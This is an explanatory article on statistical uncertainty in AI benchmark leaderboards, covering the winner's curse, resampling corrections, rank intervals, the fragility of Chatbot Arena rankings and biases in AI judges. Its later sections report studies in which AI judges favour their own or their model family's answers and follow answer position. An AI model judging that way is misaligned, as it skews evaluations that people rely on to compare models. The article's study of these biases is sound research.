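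### Deriving the winner's curse

The winner's curse got its name from auctions. When oil companies bid for drilling rights, the winner tended to be the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil. Similarly, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even if every score is unbiased.

Suppose ten models all have a true score of 70, and each measured score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score overstates its owner's true score by the largest of the ten errors. To see how large that tends to be, start with a single model. The chance that its error is below 1.5 points is 93.3 percent. The chance that all ten errors are below 1.5 is

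0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So the largest error is above 1.5 points half the time, and its average is 1.54. The leader will typically score about 71.5, and typically 70 when retested on new tasks. This drop can happen without any change in the model, because luck raised its first score.

The lowest score is too low by the same amount on average, so the table spans about 3 points even though the models are equally good. The second-highest error averages 1.0 points, so the leader beats the runner-up by about half a point on average, with no real difference between them.

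The inflation grows with the number of equally good models, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good models | Average inflation of the top score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A developer can get the same boost by testing many private variants and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 before releasing a model.

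Real differences between models reduce the inflation of the top score. If one model is far better than the rest, it will rank first whether or not it is lucky, and its score will be nearly unbiased. In a second simulation by Xu and colleagues, the two models' true scores were 10 points apart, and the average inflation was less than a hundredth of a point. Errors that all the models share don't contribute to the inflation.

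Shrinkage would completely correct the scores in the ten-model example. Those scores have zero reliability, so the formula would pull each one back to the group's average. On a real leaderboard, it is hard to choose which models belong in the group, because no clear gap separates the closely ranked models at the top from the weaker ones below.

### Estimating the inflation by redrawing the tasks

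Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the leaderboard's own data. Their method needs to know which tasks each entry solved, and takes no new runs of the models. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it works like this:

1. Put the results in a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each entry.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing the same row to come up more than once. Drawing whole rows keeps all the entries on the same tasks, so it preserves any errors they share.
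3. Rank the entries on the redrawn tasks. Take the one that comes first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the redrawn tasks. The difference shows how much the draw flattered its winner.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

The average difference is about 1.5 points, which the last step reduces to 1.12. Repeating the calculation for whichever entry comes second, third and so on gives a correction for every position in the table. Two entries tied for first place in the real results, so Xu and colleagues gave both a correction of 0.90 points, the average of the corrections for first and second place.

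It may seem wasteful to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has. But the gaps in the published scores already contain luck, and a redraw of all 500 tasks would treat those gaps as real differences. The original leader would then win too many of the redraws, and the method would underestimate the inflation. With fewer tasks, the noise in each redraw is large compared with the gaps, so entries that are nearly tied change places about as freely as they should. (The number 268 comes from 500 to the power 0.9, a rule of thumb that the researchers fixed before looking at the results.)

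Several corrections were tested on 100 simulated benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. The winner's raw score was too high by 1.41 points on average. The correction that resampled fewer tasks than the benchmark contains reduced this error to 0.21 points, while the one that resampled the full number reduced it to 0.46.

A form of shrinkage left 1.10. It probably did poorly because it treated all 173 entries as one group, like the earlier mixed group, where shrinkage hardly changed the scores.

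The same redraws give each entry a rank interval, the range of positions it could plausibly hold. Xu and colleagues count how often an entry lands in each position, then cut off the most extreme 10 percent at each end, leaving an 80 percent interval. They then sort the entries into tiers. A tier is a group of entries whose order the data cannot settle. Working down from the top, they add the next entry to a tier as long as all the intervals in it still share at least one position. Without this condition, a chain of overlaps could put two entries in the same tier even though their intervals were far apart.

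### The results for SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks

The data come from a February 2026 snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Each of its 173 entries pairs a model with the agent software that runs it.

| Position | Agent software and model | Score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1–6 |
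| 3 | TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 78.2 | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.7 | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 76.8 | 76.2 | 3–16 |

The third entry is 0.1 points behind the leaders after the adjustment. It came first in 26 percent of the redraws, compared with 31 and 29 percent for the two leaders. The top tier has 13 entries. The two entries tied for ninth place could plausibly be anywhere from fifth to 21st.

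The two leaders both use Claude 4.5 Opus, so their tie doesn't help a buyer choose which model to license. The buyer has to compare Claude 4.5 Opus with the Doubao model in third place, and the data don't establish which of the two is better.

The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, typically by 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't test any single record, because the previous record was also inflated and some of the inflation cancels out when you subtract one score from the other. A paired comparison is the direct test, and on 500 tasks the standard error of the gap is usually more than a point. A typical record gain was smaller than that, so it was weak evidence of progress by itself, though the 13 gains together are much stronger evidence.

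Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all. The correction for first place was more than 1 point on seven of them, and 12 had more than one entry in the top tier. The table shows how much the results varied:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
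| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, following instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench, realistic user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections, but the size of the lead also matters. The telecom test, with 114 tasks, has a clear leader because that entry is well ahead of its rivals.

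### Checking the correction, and its limits

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on real data by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times per benchmark. Each time, they ranked the entries on one half, corrected the winner's score, and compared it with the same entry's score on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the uncorrected error on the full benchmarks would be about 1.4 times smaller.

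On SWE-bench Verified alone, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 1.96 points to 0.18. It worked less well for lower positions. The second-place score was 0.66 points too high before the correction and 0.72 points too low after it. Across all the benchmarks, the correction removed about 70 percent of the error in first place and about half in second to fifth place. It is therefore better for judging how inflated leading scores usually are than for determining one entry's score to a tenth of a point.

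The method also gives benchmark designers a way to plan. Like the standard error, inflation halves with about four times as many tasks. Starting from the 1.12-point correction on SWE-bench Verified, the formula is

tasks needed ≈ (25.1 / target inflation in points)²

This gives about 630 tasks for an inflation of 1 point, 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth of a point. The calculation assumes that the new tasks are of the same kind and that the set of competing entries stays the same. If more closely matched entries are added, the inflation rises again.

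The correction works less well when the leader is far ahead. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, the winner's score needed almost no correction, but the method still subtracted about 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues also used one fixed set of results, so their intervals don't include variation between runs or between repeated verdicts from an AI judge. Redrawing tasks can't detect whether models saw the answers in training or developers published only their best attempts.

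The size of the top tier depends heavily on the analyst's choices. On SWE-bench Verified, it has 13 entries with 80 percent intervals, 24 with 95 percent intervals and 29 with 99 percent intervals. It shrinks to four if the analysis lets all tasks from the same software project vary together, while the score correction hardly changes. The researchers treat that version as a stress test because the benchmark has only 12 projects. Some of the difference may also arise because the final rescaling step applies only to the scores, so the rank intervals in the main analysis still reflect the noise of a 268-task benchmark. The count of 13 therefore depends on particular settings, and a buyer shouldn't treat the 14th entry as ruled out.

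### Plausible winners and rank intervals with guarantees

Xu and colleagues' intervals describe the ranks observed in the redraws. They are not guaranteed to contain the true ranks of all the entries with a stated probability. Other methods provide such a guarantee, but their answers are usually less decisive.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best to produce a set of plausible winners. The method keeps every model that the data can't show to be worse than some rival. It accounts for all the comparisons at once, so the set includes the true best model at least 95 percent of the time. On the leaderboard tasks in the study, the sets contained 8 to 35 models. A buyer can still use a long list like this by choosing from it on price, speed or privacy. But some models are in the set only because the evidence against them is weak, so membership doesn't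 show that a model is as good as the leader.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show that a rank interval also depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent. They used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each subject and 100 different wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence, nearly every model had its own rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the intervals widened, and three models could plausibly be fourth. Varying the prompt wording made much less difference than varying the subject.

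The scores were the same in each analysis. As with the choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy, a company that plans to use a model in a new field needs the wider intervals. Results also varied by subject, with some groups of models clearly separated in clinical knowledge but almost no differences between models in virology.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest an indifference margin, which means testing whether one model is better than another by more than, say, 2 points, rather than by any amount. This matters most for very large benchmarks, which can detect differences too small for any user to notice.

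In their other paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) estimate how a model will rank on a buyer's next task. They first find the model's rank interval on each task in a leaderboard, where a "task" means a whole dataset. They then sort the lower and upper ends of these intervals and leave out the most extreme ones. The remaining range should contain the model's rank on a new task of the same general kind, with a stated probability. A model that always ranks about tenth gets a narrow range, while one that ranks high on some tasks and low on others gets a wide one, even if their averages are equal.

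They also tested ordinary resampling, which repeatedly redraws the full number of tasks and records the ranks. The intervals contained the true ranks in 98 percent of cases when no models were tied, but in only 66 percent when some were. Their own method achieved 98 percent with ties. Ties are hard because if two models are equally good, a correct interval for each has to include both positions, while a resample tends to repeat the order that chance produced in the original data. Xu and colleagues use a similar resampling method but draw fewer tasks to reduce this problem.

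All these guarantees assume that evaluators check the results once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. In practice, evaluators often check a ranking as results arrive and stop when it looks clear, partly to save money. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times during the test. Methods with a nominal 5 percent error rate made at least one false claim in 30 to 51 percent of runs.

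Their solution works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly stakes part of the money on model A outscoring model B on the next task. If A isn't better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks. Large winnings are therefore good evidence that A is better. The method combines the bets on all the pairs and rejects any ordering of the models under which the gamblers' winnings would be very unlikely. Evaluators can stop early without raising the error rate, as long as they choose the models in advance and run the tasks in random order.

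### When two votes change the leader

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and predicts the votes from the differences:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every group of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms that every change of leader they report is real, but the search may have missed smaller groups of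 votes that would also change the leader.

In an older set of 57,477 votes, removing just two (about 0.003 percent) was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and in the removed votes the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect in a Bradley–Terry model. If a model has a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss lowers its estimated strength about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

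The researchers ran the same check on other collections of votes, and on sports results for comparison:

| Data | Who judged | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
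| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Neither human-judged nor AI-judged rankings were consistently more fragile. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were the least fragile because the benchmark has carefully written questions and expert judges. Its smaller size may also be part of the reason.

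Huang and colleagues removed the votes that affected the rankings most, which no random process would pick out. These percentages therefore don't measure noise, which is how much the rankings would vary with another random set of votes. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020), which introduced the technique, explains that standard errors do not capture this sensitivity. Standard errors shrink as the dataset grows, but the share of the data you would have to remove to change the result does not grow with it.

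A simple contest between two models makes the difference clear. If the models are about equally good, the leader's margin (its votes minus its rival's) has a standard error of about the square root of the number of votes. Slides by Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1 percent of the data would change it. Here is what a margin of exactly 1 percent would mean in contests of different sizes:

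| Votes | Margin of 1% | Standard error of the margin | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 55 | 0.5 |
| 57,477 | 575 | 240 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

A lead that just meets the rule could easily be luck with 3,000 votes but almost certainly isn't with a million, even though removing 1 percent of the votes would erase it in both cases. The tennis data meet the rule even though the top position depends on only six matches.

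Noise probably explains most of the instability at the top of Chatbot Arena. A lead that disappears with two votes is tiny beside a standard error of about 240 votes. The comparison is rough, because the real votes cover many pairs of models and upsets count for more, but it suggests that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in The Decoder's article *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that nobody can assume such a leader will consistently outperform the other models once deployed. She is right, but an ordinary test of the gap between the top two would lead to the same conclusion.

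A lead can also be statistically clear. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) used Chatbot Arena data to build a confidence set for the true winner, and the set contained only one model. This does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues. The two studies may have used votes from different periods, and a lead can be statistically clear in a large set of votes even if removing a small share of them would reverse it.

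The vote-removal check also identifies the votes that matter most, so somebody can read them. A strong AI judge rated both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes as unusual. If votes like these come from careless visitors, collecting more votes from the same visitors won't solve the problem, and the site needs better prompts or better judges, as Huang and colleagues recommend. But an unusual vote can also be an honest preference. Removing only the upsets that hurt one model would bias the ranking in its favour, so any rule for excluding votes should apply to every model and be set before anyone sees which models it helps.

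## How the choice of test, scoring method or judge changes the order

A larger sample or repeated runs cannot remove an error caused by the test, the scoring rule or the judge, because the same error recurs each time.

Such an error can change a ranking only if it moves models by different amounts, which it often does. Suppose a benchmark's format helps some models and hurts others, typically by 2 points, and the standard error on 500 tasks is 1.8 points. The total error is √(2² + 1.8²), or about 2.7 points. Expanding the benchmark to 50,000 tasks would cut the standard error to 0.18 points, but the total error would still be about 2.0 points. A leaderboard that reports only the usual standard error would show 0.18.

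To see the other 2 points, somebody has to measure the same teachers or models with a different instrument.

### The same teachers, different tests and scores

*Different Tests, Different Answers* (Papay, 2011) compared how teachers in one large urban school district ranked when their value-added ratings were calculated separately from three reading tests. The rank correlations between tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, where 0 means unrelated orders and 1 means identical ones. The main causes of the disagreement were the timing of the tests and measurement error. The tests also differed somewhat in content, in scaling and in which pupils took them, but these differences did not explain the disagreement.

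A value-added rating measures progress between two dates, so it depends on which dates are used. Progress from one autumn to the next includes a summer away from school, while progress from autumn to spring does not, so a teacher's rating can differ between the two even if the tests contain similar questions. Measurement error also lowers the correlations. Two tests that measured the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5 and separate errors, would correlate at only 0.5. More pupils would reduce the disagreement caused by measurement error, but not the disagreement caused by timing.

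The order can change even if the district keeps the same test, because someone has to turn pupils' answers into scores. The simplest score is the share of questions a pupil got right. Many testing programmes instead use item response theory, which estimates a pupil's ability θ from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Simpler versions leave out c or give every question the same a. If two pupils each get 15 of 20 questions right, the simplest version gives them the same ability estimate. A version in which a varies gives a higher estimate to the pupil who got the questions with higher a right.

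Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, scored the same pupils' answers to the same questions in ten ways and calculated value-added ratings from each. The 18 datasets held about 1.7 million answers from education trials in the United States, Ghana, India and elsewhere. On average, a teacher's or school's highest and lowest percentile ranks were more than 20 points apart, and over half of the teachers or schools fell in different quarters of the ranking under different scoring methods.

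Scoring methods can correlate highly and still place the same class in different quarters of a ranking. In one dataset of 20 American kindergarten classes, the ranks had a consistency of 0.97 out of 1 across the ten methods, yet 55 percent of the classes appeared in more than one quarter. The average class moved by 16.6 percentile points, or about three places, which is enough to cross a boundary when each quarter holds five classes.

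These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for a district choosing between two methods, because the gap between the highest and lowest rank grows with the number of methods compared. Gilbert and colleagues also treated the choice of method as an extra source of error:

adjusted standard error = √(standard error² + variance between scoring methods)

This raised the standard errors by about 10 percent. The typical spread between methods must then be a little under half the ordinary standard error, since √(1 + 0.46²) ≈ 1.1. So the choice of scoring method is usually a smaller problem than having too few pupils, but adding pupils doesn't solve it.

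Real testing programmes make different choices. According to the same study, Massachusetts uses a version in which questions differ in sharpness, while a New York English exam uses one in which they don't. The study's data come from trials, not from state accountability systems. In earlier research on such systems, school ranks changed substantially between two scoring methods in New York but very little in Colorado, where the researchers varied how they linked scores across grades. The methods disagreed less when every pupil had answered every question.

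### The same models, different formats and setups

AI benchmarks have had similar trouble with scoring. A tester can score a language model on a multiple-choice question in at least three ways. The first is to show the question with all its options and check which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability. The second is to show the same text but compare the probabilities of the full answers. The third is to show the question with one answer at a time, without the alternatives.

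Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tried these methods and other small changes on 11 open models, mostly using MMLU. Models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Changing the scoring method had a large effect, as did replacing the option letters with rare symbols or always putting the correct answer in the same position. In three subjects where the order of the options could not affect the meaning, shuffling them lowered Yi-6B's score by 8.3 points, moving it from third to ninth, and raised the score of one Llama 2 chat model by 6.0 points.

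Other changes hardly affected the ranking, and the instability was mostly among small and medium-sized models. The top two models, which were among the three largest, kept their places after the shuffle. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that Yi-6B had been fitted to the benchmark's style during training, but could not check because its developer had not published the training data. If they are right, Yi-6B ranked third partly because it was familiar with the format.

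The models in that study are long obsolete, but differences in setup still affect the scores of frontier models. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and reports elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup.

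Fable leads by almost 9 points if both models use the standard setup, but Astra leads by 21 if each model's best reported score counts. The second comparison is unfair to Fable unless someone adapts a setup to it with the same care. Astra's score in the adapted setup still matters to a buyer who will run it in a similar one. A buyer who plans to plug models into existing software should probably test both in that software.

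Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate capability from measurement artefacts in the scores of more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Differences in the benchmarks' difficulty accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, but this doesn't affect the order because every model was tested on the same six. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9 percent, more than its architecture (4 percent) and type of tuning (2 percent) combined.

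They then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's general ability across all six benchmarks, adjusting for size, tuning and contributor, and ranked the entries by that estimate. The new ranking had a 0.86 correlation with the published one, and about 90 percent of the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1 percent stayed in that group.

The other 39 or so did not necessarily get there by luck. The general ability leaves out whatever is specific to one benchmark, so a model that excels at following instructions loses some of its lead, even if that is what a customer wants. *AI Cartography* points out that the effect of the contributor also includes real differences in training data and technique. Many entries are slightly altered copies of the same few models, so the top of the list is crowded. The safer conclusion is that the way the leaderboard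 combined its scores heavily affected which models made the top 1 percent, but mostly did not affect which made the top tenth.

### How an AI judge's mistakes distort a pass rate

An AI judge adds its own errors to those of the benchmark. When it marks each answer as pass or fail, two numbers describe how well it does. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The pass rate that the tester sees is

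observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

The first part counts good answers that the judge passed, and the second counts bad answers that slipped through. Suppose 70 percent of model A's answers are good and 66 percent of model B's are, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The last column shows what happens if the judge is more lenient with B's bad answers, failing only 70 percent of them:

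| | Model A | Model B | Model B with a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| Good answers that pass | 63.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Bad answers that pass | 6.0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Observed pass rate | 69.0% | 66.2% | 69.6% |

When the judge has the same error rates for both models, the order stays correct but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. The sampling noise stays about the same, so it takes roughly twice as many tasks to detect the difference (1/0.7² ≈ 2.0).

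The lenient judge puts B ahead by 0.6 points. Because this error does not depend on sample size, adding more tasks would only make the tester more certain of the wrong order.

If the judge's error rates are known, the first formula can be turned around:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 70 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the correction to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

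The correction requires the right error rates for each model. A tester who assumes a specificity of 0.8 for both models will adjust B's score from 69.6 percent to 70.9 percent and still rank it first. A correction that uses the same two error rates for every model can never change the order, because it rescales all the scores in the same way. Bringing model B's score back to 66 percent requires using a specificity of 0.7 for that model.

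### Do judges treat all models alike?

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI models don't judge their own answers impartially. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because all the judges ranked the same text, a model that ranked its own strong answer highly didn't count as favouring itself if the others ranked it just as highly.

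The models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed the bias. Giving the judges a grading rubric did not remove it. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. The study has no human ranking of the answers, so it can't show which judge was right in any one case. A model may rank its own answer highly because it relies on the same medical assumptions when it judges as when it writes. Whatever the cause, a hospital comparing models gives a candidate an advantage by also using it as the judge.

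Choosing another model from the same developer may not solve the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), with no judge seeing its own output. Comparing how strongly a judge supports its own family's answers with how strongly it supports the others mixes family bias with answer quality. On that measure, Qwen looks biased by 16 points and Yi looks neutral, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

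The researchers instead compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 percent. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent, and the others gave them 42.1 percent. Each judge therefore favoured its own family by 7.6 points. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, and adjusting for human annotators' blind verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect. A bias of this size could easily reorder a leaderboard, since the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of one version of AlpacaEval 2 was 1.09 points. The study did not rerank AlpacaEval to test this.

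The order in which the judge saw the answers had an even larger effect. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Choosing at random would change the winner only 50 percent of the time, so the judges were partly following position, and they chose the first answer 78 percent of the time. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels this bias, but it also turns every reversed verdict into a tie, which here discarded more than half of the evidence. These judges were fairly old models running in compressed form, so newer ones may do much better.

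Much of the favouritism seems to come from familiar style. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the favouritism towards the judge's own family by 61 percent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. Its ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. In blind judging, self-preference disappeared, and the models showed a small bias against their own choices.

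Chae and colleagues also found that the models gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. But when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the true authors' names, self-preference fell very slightly, by 0.09 positions. The effect of names may therefore depend on the task. Hiding names is easy, but it doesn't hide the style.

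The length of an answer can also affect AI judges and human raters differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of verbosity for the same answers. The AI ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The AI judges were close to counting words, while people apparently also reacted to something else, such as whether the words were needed.

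The paper also warns that the usual defences, such as using several judges, reporting how well they agree and swapping the order of the answers, don't remove a bias that all the judges share, because they only deal with differences between judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5 percent of the pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across model families.

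### Calibrating a judge on human labels

To find out how lenient a judge is, a tester can ask people to label a sample of answers and then see how often the judge agrees. The labelled good answers give an estimate of sensitivity, and the labelled bad ones give an estimate of specificity. These estimates are noisy, and the noise carries over into the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

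[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate over n judged answers, θ is the true rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and people have labelled m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones. For model A with 500 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is about 4.5 points. With unlimited judged answers, the first term vanishes, but the standard error is still 3.5 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula, in which more automated judgments cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the human labels.

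Someone with 200 human labels could also skip the judge. Labelling a random 200 of model A's answers gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points, which is slightly better than the corrected judge achieves with unlimited answers. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to classify more than about 85 percent of both passing and failing answers correctly before it can beat human labels alone, and even then it does so only for some true pass rates. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, where the verdicts were easier, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Judges have improved since then, so more of them may now be accurate enough, but that also depends on the task.

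Calibrating separately for each model can repair a ranking. Lee and colleagues used human votes to put six old models in order, then checked how often an AI judge's verdicts reproduced the whole order across 100 random splits of the data:

| Judge | Share of human votes used for calibration | Raw order correct | Corrected order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
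| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The six models' win rates ran from 21 to 85 percent, with at least 5.8 points between neighbours, yet Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never ranked them correctly. Correction helped both of the weaker judges a lot. It made GPT-4.1's ranking worse when there were few labels, because the raw order was already mostly right and the correction added noise, but it improved the ranking when there were four times as many labels.

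So correction requires human labels, and a close contest can require many of them. In the earlier example, the models were ranked in the wrong order because the specificity was 0.8 for one and 0.7 for the other. To detect that difference at the usual 95 percent standard, people would have to label about 140 bad answers from each model. Only about a third of the answers are bad, so they would have to read more than 400 from each.

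The correction still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, which some other methods can't handle. It requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rate in both, but that rate can change when the answers in the test are longer or written in another style. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that calibrates a judge for different groups of answers, and cautions that it may not protect groups that are missing from the calibration data. A newly released model's answers are often such a group because nobody has labelled them yet, and that model is also the one a company is deciding whether to adopt.

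All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5 percent of the pairs. Some of the disagreement between an AI judge and a human label therefore comes from human error or from differences of taste that calibration cannot settle.

### Agreement with experts is not the same as usefulness

When schools judge teaching by observation, the rating depends on the observer. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used data from a large American study in which 63 observers rated mathematics lessons with one rubric and 19 rated them with another. The observers had to earn certification and keep recalibrating while they worked. The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is calibrating it on human labels. But 63 observers have partly different biases, which tend to average out, while running one AI judge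 63 times mostly repeats the same biases.

A judge that agrees perfectly with trained observers may still measure the wrong thing. A score is valid if it measures what the decision needs it to measure, which is separate from whether it is reliable. The lesson data allow an unusual test of validity because they link expert ratings of fourth- and fifth-grade lessons to value-added measures of how much the teachers' pupils learned.

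Hardy and Kim gave transcripts of the lessons to 16 language models and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. They then checked whether each model put pairs of lessons in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the pupils' learning gains. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases they gave higher marks to lessons whose pupils had learned less.

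Combining the models didn't help. Giving more weight to those that did well on tests of teaching knowledge often weakened the agreement with learning, and so did counting only the lessons on which models were unanimous. Versions with more reasoning did no better. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 percent of the error, so switching models or rewriting the prompt would probably have changed little. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share an idea of good teaching from their training text, which contains hardly any real classroom talk.

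Learning gains are an unreliable standard, however, because value-added measures are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year rather than one lesson. A transcript also leaves out much of what happens in a classroom. These problems push agreement toward zero even for an excellent judge, so they explain weak agreement better than negative agreement. The sample covers only one subject in two grades, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The value-added measures are also based on test scores, so they share the weaknesses that Papay found.

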